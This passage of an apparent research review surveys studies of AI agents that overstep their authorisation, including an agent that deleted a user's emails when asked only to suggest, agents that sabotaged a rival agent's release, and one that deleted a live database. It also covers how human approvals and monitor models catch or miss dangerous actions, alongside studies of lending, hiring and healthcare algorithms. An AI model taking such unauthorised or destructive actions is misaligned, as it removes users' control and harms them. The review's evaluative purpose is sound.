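Both models were less likely to make unsafe tool calls on requests they had refused in chat. The reported totals imply that Llama made unsafe calls on 23% of the requests it had refused and about 48% of those it hadn't. For Qwen the figures are 52% and about 62%, so its chat refusals barely predicted whether it would make an unsafe call.

Gupta and colleagues also measured a refusal signal inside the models. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers for harmful and harmless chat prompts and treated the difference as a refusal signal, whose strength they could measure on any other prompt. With tools available, the signal at the point where the model chooses what to do weakened in four of the five models and hardly changed in Llama. In all five, a weaker signal predicted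 unsafe calls. When a run with an unsafe call was compared with a run without one, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time.

The next experiment only partly supports the idea, suggested by this result, that tools cause unsafe calls by weakening refusal. When the researchers restored the signal to its strength in chat, only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls disappeared in four of the models. In Gemma, 90% disappeared, nearly always because the model stopped calling tools. At least 80% of the calls that the five models still made were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model calls tools much more than how safely it uses them.

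The prompts with tools also named the tools, so the wording changed along with the model's abilities. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) kept the wording the same in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They told two older open models that the rules forbade bank transfers over $1,000 and splitting a payment to avoid the limit. A model refused to move $2,000 when asked in chat, but moved the whole sum when given the same request and a working transfer tool.

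The paper contrasts rule-breaking rates of up to 85% with tools and 0% without, but the zero is true by definition because a model with no transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer. It is fairer to compare rule-breaking with tools to rule-breaking advice in chat. Llama 3.1 never gave such advice, yet with tools it broke the rules or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the user framed the request. With tools, Mistral 7B's rate rose from 18% to 57% on requests that needed some arithmetic and stayed at 18% on emergencies. These results are the best evidence here that tools themselves can make a model behave worse, though they cover only one kind of task.

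### Training on refusals

Cartagena and Teixeira suspect that the problem comes from training, because developers mostly train models to refuse in text. If so, more text training might not help. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tried more text training in a pilot on seven small open models. They trained each model to refuse 80 harmful requests in plain text and answer 80 harmless ones, with no tool calls in the training. They then tested the models on different harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool for fetching the page.

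In three models, tool calls on harmful requests fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, and the models still fetched the page for about 95% or more of harmless requests. Of the other four, one began ignoring about a fifth of harmless requests, two stopped fetching pages for harmless requests, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls. The pilot, which trained each model only once, shows that refusal training can carry over to tools but can't be relied on to do so.

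The study also shows that a model can be unsafe even if it makes no tool calls. Before the extra training, Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67% of them, mostly from what it had already learned.

### An assistant told only to suggest

A model that oversteps when its user wants nothing harmful is closer to misalignment. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which Emily asks an agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily checks at once and finds that the archived threads were unimportant and the deleted emails were promotions.

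This run would pass a test for damage and a test of whether the agent finished the job. AuthorizationBench, a set of tests built by Zhang and colleagues, would record that the agent completed the task but also took an unauthorised action. Each of its tasks has an instruction, a description of what counts as finished, and a list of actions that the user did not authorise. In this case, the list would contain archiving and deleting.

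Emily asked the agent for advice, but it acted instead. Suppose an agent judges 50 messages worthless, and one of them is an unpaid invoice. If it only suggests deleting them, she may spot the invoice on the list, but if it deletes them itself, she has to notice that something is missing. The agent is equally wrong about the invoice in both cases, but when it deletes the messages, all of its judgments take effect, which nobody chose. Telling an agent only to advise is therefore weaker protection than giving it no means to act, because an agent that can act may do so without permission.

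Zhang and colleagues expanded 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks, ranging from office work to healthcare. They ran each task with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three *harnesses* (the software that runs a model and executes its tool calls), for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs, and the rates for the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. Reasoning effort made almost no difference, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

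In matched tasks, the agents overstepped more often when they faced only ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions in their materials (17.6%).

The models also overstepped about as often when it would do damage as when it wouldn't. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, the rates were 17.9% where the unauthorised action would directly harm safety or privacy and 20.8% where it would not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Harmless oversteps are therefore useful warnings, because an agent that deletes promotions without asking may well do the same to an invoice.

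### Whether asking first helps

The agent consulted the user before finishing the task in about a third of runs. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of these runs and 21.6% of the others. This is a correlation, because the agents chose when to ask. It remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and field of work, but tasks differ in other ways. Some may make the limits of the job obvious, so that agents both ask more and overstep less. If agents instead ask mostly when a task is difficult, the comparison could understate the effect of asking. Randomly assigning agents to ask or not to ask would show whether asking reduces overstepping.

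Even if asking caused the whole difference, making every agent ask would lower the overall rate only from 19.2% to about 14%. The simulated user was also better than most real users because it answered immediately and was instructed to refuse every proposal that went beyond the task. In Yan's experiment with an email and travel assistant, people who reviewed every action approved two in five of those that overreached.

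All ten models tested in *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) also asked the user less often when carrying out tasks than when judging proposed actions. The models first saw a proposed action in each of 48 situations and chose whether to act, ask permission, request missing information or refuse. They then received the same situations as tasks to carry out with tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgments, but only 4.2% of its tasks ended with a question.

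Tools may not be the cause, because the task version also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission. The models did seem to recognize the limits. When the user had not requested an action, their willingness to take it fell by 78 to 100 percentage points in the judgment version, while support among three human annotators fell by only 28 points. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written rule that specified whether to ask, they made the right choice at least 97% of the time. A company that doesn't want its agent to delete emails should probably say so in the instructions, because the agent may not infer it from the word "suggest".

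### How the options are presented

In one experiment, changing the wording of a list in the prompt took agents from never interfering with each other's work to always doing so. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) describes two agents preparing separate software releases on shared machines before a deadline. Each agent was responsible for its own release, but the system also let it cancel or restart the other's. Kanchi kept the tools and permissions the same and varied three things: whether an agent's reward depended on its own result or on beating the other agent, whether the prompt listed interference as an option, and whether the prompt stated what the agent would gain from interfering. The table shows how many of the 52 episodes in each condition included interference.

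| Reward | Option listed | Gain stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | No | Yes or no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Beating the other | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Beating the other | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Agents interfered only when the prompt listed interference as an option, although they always had the tool for it. Under competition, stating the gain from interfering raised the number of times DeepSeek interfered from 3 to 48. Sonnet 4.5 scored either 0% or 100% on the same job with the same powers, depending on the prompt, which makes it hard to say how misaligned a model is. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore strongly influence the result, even if they think of the list as a formatting choice.

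Part of the effect may be specific to this setting. The agent that started behind didn't finish its own release in any of 1,247 episodes, so it may not have had a realistic honest alternative. GLM-5 also returned many empty replies when the prompt didn't list the option, which makes its zeros less informative.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in a combined 100 episodes, though 20 of those episodes did not list interfering as an option. When the models explained a refusal, they mostly mentioned harm or unfairness to the other agent. They mentioned that the work belonged to someone else only about 28% of the time. Concern about harm is welcome, but it might not stop an agent from deleting Emily's promotions, because deleting them hurts nobody.

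### Overstepping and harm

In a second simulation, Kanchi tested whether keeping agents within their authority prevents harm. Two agents each had a security incident to resolve and competed for a shared slot that both needed. With no controls, one agent's conduct was associated with the other missing a deadline it could have met in 15 of 40 episodes for Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 40 for DeepSeek. Software that blocked any action on the other agent's incident reduced both counts to zero.

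The software checked only whose incident an action applied to. Each agent was allowed to set the urgency of its own incident, so it could still delay the other agent by exaggerating that urgency. This was rare, but in one episode it made the other agent miss its deadline. That episode used a different control, in which a second model reviewed each action.

Harm and overstepping can therefore occur separately. Emily's agent exceeded its authority but did no damage. The June loan model wrongly refuses 40 people a month while staying within its authority, and it would get a perfect score on a test like AuthorizationBench.

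Zhang and colleagues argue that overstepping is wrong in itself because it damages trust and the user's control. Most people whose assistant went through their emails uninvited would agree. But losing a sense of control is a different kind of harm from losing a mortgage, and a single "violation rate" doesn't measure how much of either occurred.

### From the sandbox to the world

Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from known failures, put pressure on the agent in each one, and made sure that nothing would block the unauthorised action. Their results therefore don't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. If only one in fifty everyday tasks presented similar conditions, and agents overstepped in a fifth of those and in no others, the overall rate would be about 0.4%. That is far below one in five, but it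 would still mean four incidents a day at a company that delegates 1,000 tasks daily.

Rates of misbehaviour in other tests vary with how hard the designers made it for agents to behave well. In *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), agents test the security of websites and can reach the goal only by breaking the client's stated limits. Eight models broke them in 13% to 66% of runs, which Caldwell and colleagues treat as an upper bound for work where a permitted route exists. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents both a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. It included only tasks where agents had overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs, so its rates of up to 61% also come from tasks selected because they tempt agents to overstep.

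These studies seem to disagree about whether more capable models overstep more. Cao and colleagues found that they do, with overstepping rates of 43% to 61% for the models that completed the most tasks. Zhang and colleagues found no link. The most likely explanation is that Cao and colleagues included much weaker models, which have few chances to overstep because they get little done. One of these completed 27% of tasks and overstepped in 3% of runs. Among capable models, the link can reverse. In ScopeBench, Claude Opus 4.8 was better at the security tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and stayed within the limits more often, by 36 percentage points.

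Language models also do much of the scoring. The model that judged AuthorizationBench agreed with a human on 97 of 100 runs, which is accurate enough to estimate the overall rate but not to confirm small differences. ScopeBench partly uses a hidden code that an agent can obtain only by breaking the limits, so a correct code proves a violation. Its model judge then flagged another 331 of the 1,440 runs with stated limits. A human audit found that the judge had missed none of 36 violations but had flagged some runs without violations, so the true total is probably a little lower.

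The lack of real stakes in these tests is harder to correct for. The mock tools in *Mind the GAP* return data without a login, whereas a real hospital's system would block some of those calls. Models may also recognise a test and behave better than they would in real use, which Kanchi considers a possible explanation for Opus 5.5's restraint. Or they may behave worse because they can tell that nothing is real. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

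The tests also don't measure how long damage lasts. AuthorizationBench gave agents five minutes per task, and no user had to deal with the results afterward. Emily checked her mailbox immediately, but someone who trusted the agent might not look in the deleted items folder until the mail program had emptied it.

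## Statistical studies of lending, hiring and care allocation

Banks, employers and hospitals have used software to score people for years, and their records show what later happened to the loans, the workers and the patients. Some let the software decide, some leave the decision to staff, and many let staff overrule the software. Comparing their results comes closer than any laboratory experiment to comparing the bank in January with the bank in June. Most of this software is simpler than today's language models, but its scores affect real loans, jobs and medical care.

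### Lending with less human discretion

In spring 2020 the US government launched the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to small firms so that they could keep paying their staff during the pandemic. Private lenders handled the applications. The government guaranteed every loan in full, set its size as a multiple of the firm's payroll and paid the lender a fee, so lenders did not need to worry about whether a firm would repay. But they received far more applications than they could process and had to choose whom to serve first.

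Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, inferred the owners' race from names and locations for 4.2 million of these loans. Black-owned firms received 3.3% of the loans from small banks, which did much of the work by hand, and 6.2% of those from the four largest banks. They received 26.5% of the loans from online lenders with highly automated systems.

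Black owners may have preferred online lenders, so Howell and colleagues also followed 20 small and medium-sized banks that automated partway through the program. Outside software took over checking documents, screening for fraud, applying the eligibility rules and making a decision, while customers saw the same website as before. Compared with similar banks that did not automate, these banks increased the share of their loans going to Black-owned firms by six percentage points, from 4.4%. Among loans of similar size to similar firms in similar places, the increase was 4.3 points.

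Automation removed staff discretion, but it also made small loans cheaper to process, and Black-owned firms tended to need small loans. This second effect helps explain the drop from six points to 4.3. The remaining 4.3 points are better evidence of how staff had been choosing. Howell and colleagues found a larger increase in areas with more anti-Black prejudice, measured by racist web searches and other indicators, which suggests that some staff had been discriminating.

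The loan marketplace Lendio provided another test by sending about 280,000 completed applications to lenders almost at random. Black-owned firms did as well as other firms when their applications went to an online lender. When their applications went to a conventional lender, they were 3.9 percentage points less likely than other firms to get a loan from that lender and 5.8 points more likely to get no loan at all.

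In this program, the staff were more misaligned than the software. The government wanted money to reach eligible firms. The software applied the eligibility rules, while some staff apparently added their own preferences. But the software only had to check payroll records, not predict who would repay, so it did not need a proxy such as on-time payment in the first year.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned car loan applications to either a human underwriter or a fully automated system. Across the 140,000 applications analysed, the automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often. If 100 in every 1,000 loans from human underwriters defaulted, for example, about 93 in every 1,000 from the automated system would.

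People and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was also wider at underwriting thresholds where a human underwriter's interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. Indarte (2021), in comments that share the study's title, *Rise of the Machines*, describes these as the cases where people gained most from strategic manipulation.

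Because of the random assignment, this is the strongest evidence here that removing human discretion can improve results. But profit and default are the lender's measures of success. The machine's loans carried higher interest rates, so borrowers probably paid for some of the extra profit. Both measures also cover only loans the lender made, so they would not reflect the harm if the machine wrongly refused someone like the wedding photographer.

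Khoei points out that many lenders still depend mainly on human underwriters, despite results like these. One possible reason is that a model trained in ordinary years may fail in a crisis, when an experienced underwriter might notice that the old patterns no longer hold. An experiment can measure this benefit of human underwriting only if a crisis occurs while it is running.

### Managers and judges who overrule the software

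Many organisations choose a middle course and let people overrule the software. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied this at 15 firms that recruit for the same low-skilled service job, something like data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test that rated 48% of them green (the best), 32% yellow and 20% red. Hiring managers saw the rating but could choose anyone.

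After a firm introduced the test, its new workers stayed about 25% longer. This mattered because the typical worker left after 99 days, and the first few weeks of that time were paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then looked at what happened when managers went against the test. They counted one exception for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired the worse-rated one and not the better-rated one. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and vacancies. Suppose a manager has two jobs to fill, and three green and two yellow applicants. Hiring one of each passes over two greens for one yellow, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would make six, so the manager's exception rate is two out of six, or 33%.

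The average exception rate was 22%. Managers with a rate about ten percentage points above average hired people who stayed for roughly 6% less time, or six days less for the typical worker. The test also helped less where managers overruled it more often. It increased job tenure by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above the average.

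Managers weren't randomly assigned to follow or ignore the test, so these figures could have other explanations. The data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned down the job looks the same as one who ignored them. Some managers may also have faced unusually weak green applicants. To check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. If managers had good reasons for their exceptions, the people they chose first should have stayed longer. Instead, green applicants who had lost out to a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red one did, and yellow applicants who had lost out to a red one stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants who had lost out to a yellow one stayed only 4% longer, which could be due to chance.

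Length of stay is also a proxy. A firm might prefer a fast worker who leaves after three months to a slow one who stays for a year, and managers might have been choosing the fast ones. Hoffman and colleagues could measure output per hour for about a quarter of the hires. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, so the extra turnover does not seem to have been offset by higher output.

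These results are averages, and some people may be much better at overruling an algorithm than others. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found such differences among judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode an algorithm's recommendation, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

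A court could prevent many bad overrides by banning them all, but it would also lose the judgment of its best judges. It could instead allow overrides only by judges who are good at them, but these judges are hard to identify because nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues had to develop new statistical methods to deal with this problem.

Judges also feel some pressure to follow the recommendation. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that recommendations change how much a judge risks by making a decision. Presumably a judge who releases someone against advice takes the blame if that person commits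 a crime, while a judge who followed the advice can cite it in defense. A loan officer runs a similar risk by approving an application marked "refuse", and so may follow the model without believing it.

### A care programme that predicted the wrong thing

In the hiring and car-loan studies, the software's objective seems to have been close to what its owner wanted. The objective of a scoring system for American hospital patients was further from what its owner wanted. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, could see both the system's predictions and how its patients fared.

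The hospital ran a programme that gave patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. It could not afford to enrol everybody, so it used commercial software to find the patients who needed the programme most. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Cost seemed a sensible proxy for need because sick people usually cost more than healthy ones and insurers already record costs. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made it harder for Black patients to get care, and that distrust and discrimination may have played a part.

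The software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, the average cost was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so an auditor checking predictions against costs would have found little wrong. Checking patients' health would have revealed a large gap, since Black patients at the 97th percentile of the score had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

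The hospital used the same faulty score both to select patients automatically and to advise doctors. The system automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those from the 55th percentile up to that point to their own doctors, who saw information from the patients' records and considered whether to enrol them.

The automatic route did not enrol every patient above the upper threshold. About 3% of patients were above it by definition, but the programme enrolled only 1.3% of the sample by both routes together. Eligibility rules, doctors or the patients themselves must have kept many of the rest out.

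Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer ranking to see how much the proxy mattered. The simulation repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the automatic threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the two patients nearest the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors corrected very little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking the same number of patients at random at each score would have made the figure 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%. By this measure, doctors and others involved closed only about a tenth of the gap they could have closed without changing anyone's score.

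The doctors were qualified and were making decisions about real patients with medical records in front of them, so lack of skill or motivation is not an obvious explanation. The way cases reached them may be a better one. A doctor was asked whether a particular patient would benefit, and for most of the patients the software flagged, the answer may well have been yes. The question did not prompt the doctor to look for a sicker patient further down the list. Patients below the 55th percentile did not reach a doctor through this process, so doctors had no recommendation about them to overrule.

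Changing the objective worked much better than review. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic illnesses that flared up during the year. NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary from an American health research foundation, reports that adding a prediction of chronic illnesses to the model reduced the racial bias by 84%.

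Having doctors involved also did not reveal the problem quickly. The patients' data came from 2013 to 2015, and the study appeared in October 2019. Someone may have noticed earlier without saying so publicly, but the published discovery came from comparing averages across almost 50,000 patients. Unlike the observant loan officer, the hospital's doctors had little chance of spotting the fault, because no single case looked wrong.

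### Recruiters with a larger pool

Recruiters in Denmark did more than the doctors to offset their software's bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contacts 15 to 25 people. Since 2023, recruiters have first seen a list of 100 candidates recommended by an AI, which they can use or skip.

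The study measures gender balance with a ratio called *conditional demographic parity*:

ratio = share of available women contacted ÷ share of available men contacted

A ratio of 1 means women and men are equally likely to hear from a recruiter. At 0.8, recruiters contact eight women for every ten men, if equal numbers are available. American regulators use 0.8 as a rule of thumb for when a gap deserves attention, though it has no special status in Denmark.

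| Who chose the candidates | Vacancies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| AI alone (its top-ranked candidates) | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI's list, all contacts | 37,070 | 0.854 |
| The same recruiters, contacts from the AI's list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| The same recruiters, contacts from their own later searches | 37,070 | 0.876 |

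The second row is hypothetical, since Jobindex never let the AI contact people by itself. It shows what would have happened if the AI had contacted its highest-ranked candidates for each vacancy, up to the number the recruiter contacted. Women did worst in this hypothetical case and best when recruiters looked at the AI's list and then did their own search. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the AI learned its bias from years when recruiters could still see candidates' names and photographs.

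The comparison between recruiters who used the AI and those who skipped it is weak because recruiters chose when to use it, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy looked. This matters a great deal because the ratio compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, whether or not they could do the job. About 81% of the CVs in the electrician category belong to men, so a recruiter who picked electricians from that category without regard to gender would score only about 0.25. If recruiters skipped the AI more often for electricians than for receptionists, the lists they made without it would look less balanced even if the AI had no effect.

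Kaya and Bogers also calculated ratios within each of 87 job categories, and found that recruiters contacted women less often than men in 74 of them. The mix of jobs therefore does not fully explain the bias. But they did not calculate these ratios separately for vacancies with and without the AI. Doing so would have made the main comparison much fairer.

The advantage from using the AI is also small. The paper reports 0.063, but the two averages, 0.854 and 0.813, differ by 0.041. The 0.063 figure matches the gap between recruiters' later searches and the searches of those who skipped the AI.

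The evidence that recruiters improved on the AI is better, because it comes from the same vacancies. Where recruiters looked at the list, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, compared with 0.854 for the people recruiters eventually contacted. The recruiters' changes did not seem to make the lists less useful. Candidates on more balanced lists were very slightly more likely to reply positively, though Jobindex doesn't know who got the jobs.

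### Why the recruiters did not copy the AI

This seems to contradict the University of Washington experiment, in which a severely biased AI moved people between two thirds and four fifths of the way to complete agreement with it. For Jobindex, the figures are 0.813 for recruiters working alone, 0.710 for the AI's top candidates and 0.791 for the candidates recruiters chose from the AI's list, so by a similar calculation the AI moved recruiters only about a fifth of the way. This estimate is rough because the figure for recruiters working alone comes from different vacancies, but the contrast is large.

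The size of the AI's bias doesn't explain the difference, because people in the laboratory copied even a moderate bias almost exactly. The Danish AI's bias was fairly mild, at about eight women in every 20 contacts, where equal treatment would give nine or ten.

A more likely reason is that the recruiters had more to choose from. People in the experiment saw only five candidates, so they had few alternatives if they rejected the AI's choice. A Danish recruiter could ignore 80 of the AI's 100 suggestions and still fill a list, or search the whole database instead. Judging by the ratios, roughly three quarters of the contacts came from recruiters' own searches. On average, recruiters saw 106 CVs for each vacancy and opened about 24, which is much more work than most reviewers of AI advice do.

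Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters may have wanted more diverse lists, consciously or not, but the search results hid names, photographs and gender, so the recruiters were probably not correcting the AI's bias on purpose. They may have searched in ways that did not share that bias. If so, a bank could learn more from a loan officer who looks for good borrowers independently than from one who checks the model's refusals. This would fit the laboratory evidence that people use AI better when they form their own view first.

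Jobindex never retrained the AI during the 27 months of the study, so the AI kept recommending too few women while recruiters corrected some of the imbalance by hand. If Jobindex had started contacting the AI's top candidates automatically, most of the bias would have returned immediately.

### When an override is a mistake

An override is usually a mistake if the software has a sound goal and pursues it more accurately than the person does. This seems to have been true for most of the managers and judges who overruled their software. Overrides are more valuable when the software has the wrong goal, because they can protect people, but a wrong goal doesn't make people any better at overriding. The hospital's doctors had medical records and presumably wanted to help the sickest patients, yet they corrected very little.

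An organisation's own records can mislead it about which situation it is in. In the hospital's data, the 3% of patients ranked highest by a model trained on cost accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the 3% ranked highest by a model trained on chronic illness. Judged by cost, the second model looks worse, even though it is better for patients. So would a doctor who chose sicker but cheaper patients over expensive ones. If the hospital had used Hoffman and colleagues' method with cost as the outcome, it could have concluded that its best doctors were biased or mistaken.

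A second outcome, which the software was not trained to predict, helps show whether overrides were right. Hoffman and colleagues used output per hour, and Obermeyer and colleagues used blood pressure readings and laboratory tests. The bank could check whether old loans were eventually repaid in full. Suppose its officers once approved 200 people whom the model recommended refusing. In the first year 120 of them paid late, so by the model's measure the officers were wrong 60% of the time. By the end of the loans, 184 of the 200 (92%) had repaid in full. If borrowers the model approved repaid at the same rate, the model was wrong to treat these 200 as worse risks.

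The bank can make this comparison only because somebody overruled the model. After June, every refusal goes out automatically, so the bank never finds out whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. It could find out by approving a small random sample of the applicants the model rejects. Some of those loans would go bad, but without them the bank's records would contain no evidence that the model's goal was wrong.

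## Usage data and incident records from deployed agents

The company that runs the model sees an agent's tool calls but rarely learns what they led to. The public mostly hears about agents when something has gone wrong.

### How much people let agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest set of usage figures. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and used its model, Claude, to classify them. A person appeared to have some part in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

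The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is harder to interpret, because it is a share of tool calls, not jobs. A coding agent may read and edit files a hundred times for every step that matters. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of jobs with 100 calls would include at least one irreversible action. The true share of jobs is probably lower, since irreversible actions cluster in jobs like answering customers, but it could still be far above 0.8%. However, some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests that affected nobody.

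People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, like editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, like writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and because experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also take on harder tasks.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. Newer users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used the agent 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the stretch of work between a request and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that, with experience, people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

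This is plausible, but most interruptions don't seem to be about preventing damage. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People also need enough time to step in. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, and agents have done serious damage in less. The longest turns are hard to supervise because few people will watch a screen for that long. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

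### What people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 users were approving 97% of the agent's permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. A quarter of sessions began with all permission requests turned off.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading permission requests. To test whether people read them, Anthropic hired a research vendor, which gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and about 86% approved it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

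The testers did much worse than the participants in Yan's experiment, who blocked three in five overreaching actions when they had to approve every action. Yan's participants judged things like a $25 lounge pass, which anyone can understand. The testers had to judge shell commands, which take some expertise to read, while trying to finish something else. They were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had little to lose.

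Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections are probably about taste or approach, so this doesn't show that people would catch a dangerous plan. But it does suggest that they read plans, whereas they may stop reading requests to run commands after seeing many of them.

Anthropic responded with "auto mode", in which a second model, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the human tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. On August 14 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, so the early 2026 figures on automatic approval predate this change.

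A gap of 800 to six is too large to put down to a favourable test, though Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result, since users of auto mode get more done. The stronger objection is that the commands were clearly dangerous, and real trouble is often less obvious. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of the checker on 52 real actions in which its agent had gone too far, it missed 17%. In most of the misses, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

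Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for was found in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have included riskier work.

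### What 695 incidents have in common

Usage data show how much authority agents have but reveal little about what happens when they fail. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied failures in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, using two public collections of AI incidents with 3,754 records in total. They searched for product names, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates, which they checked against news reports and other sources. They excluded 255 because the system wasn't an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the harm had not arisen between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

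That left 695 incidents. The researchers checked 280 of the records their search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230, or roughly a quarter of all the incidents that belonged.

They then sorted the incidents into two bands. In the 453 low-autonomy cases, the user took part in each of the agent's contributions. In the 242 high-autonomy cases, the agent led the work while the user delegated, approved or watched. These bands don't correspond to advising and acting. An Alexa speaker that recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees counts as low-autonomy, though it acted. An agent whose user approves each proposal can count as high-autonomy.

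Wang and colleagues identified twelve types of failure, all of which occurred in both bands. The table lists seven of them. Each percentage is the share of incidents in that band that involved that type of failure, and an incident could involve several types.

| Type of failure | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent went beyond the request | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Users couldn't tell where content came from | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
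| Error went unnoticed until it had effects | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| No time to stop the action | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Access or authority stretched beyond its purpose | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| No effective way to repair the damage | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Unhealthy dependence on the agent | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

The finding that every type occurs in both bands is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers built the categories from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases and made some categories very broad. "Going beyond the request" covers both an image tool that gave an Asian student lighter skin and blue eyes when she wanted a more professional headshot and an agent that bought groceries when someone asked about prices.

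The main finding is that the same type of failure changes, first in its form, as an agent does more between one moment of human involvement and the next. A person can still reject a wrong answer, but a wrong action has already altered a file or an account by the time anyone looks. In one case, a coding agent doing a routine job on a test system deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

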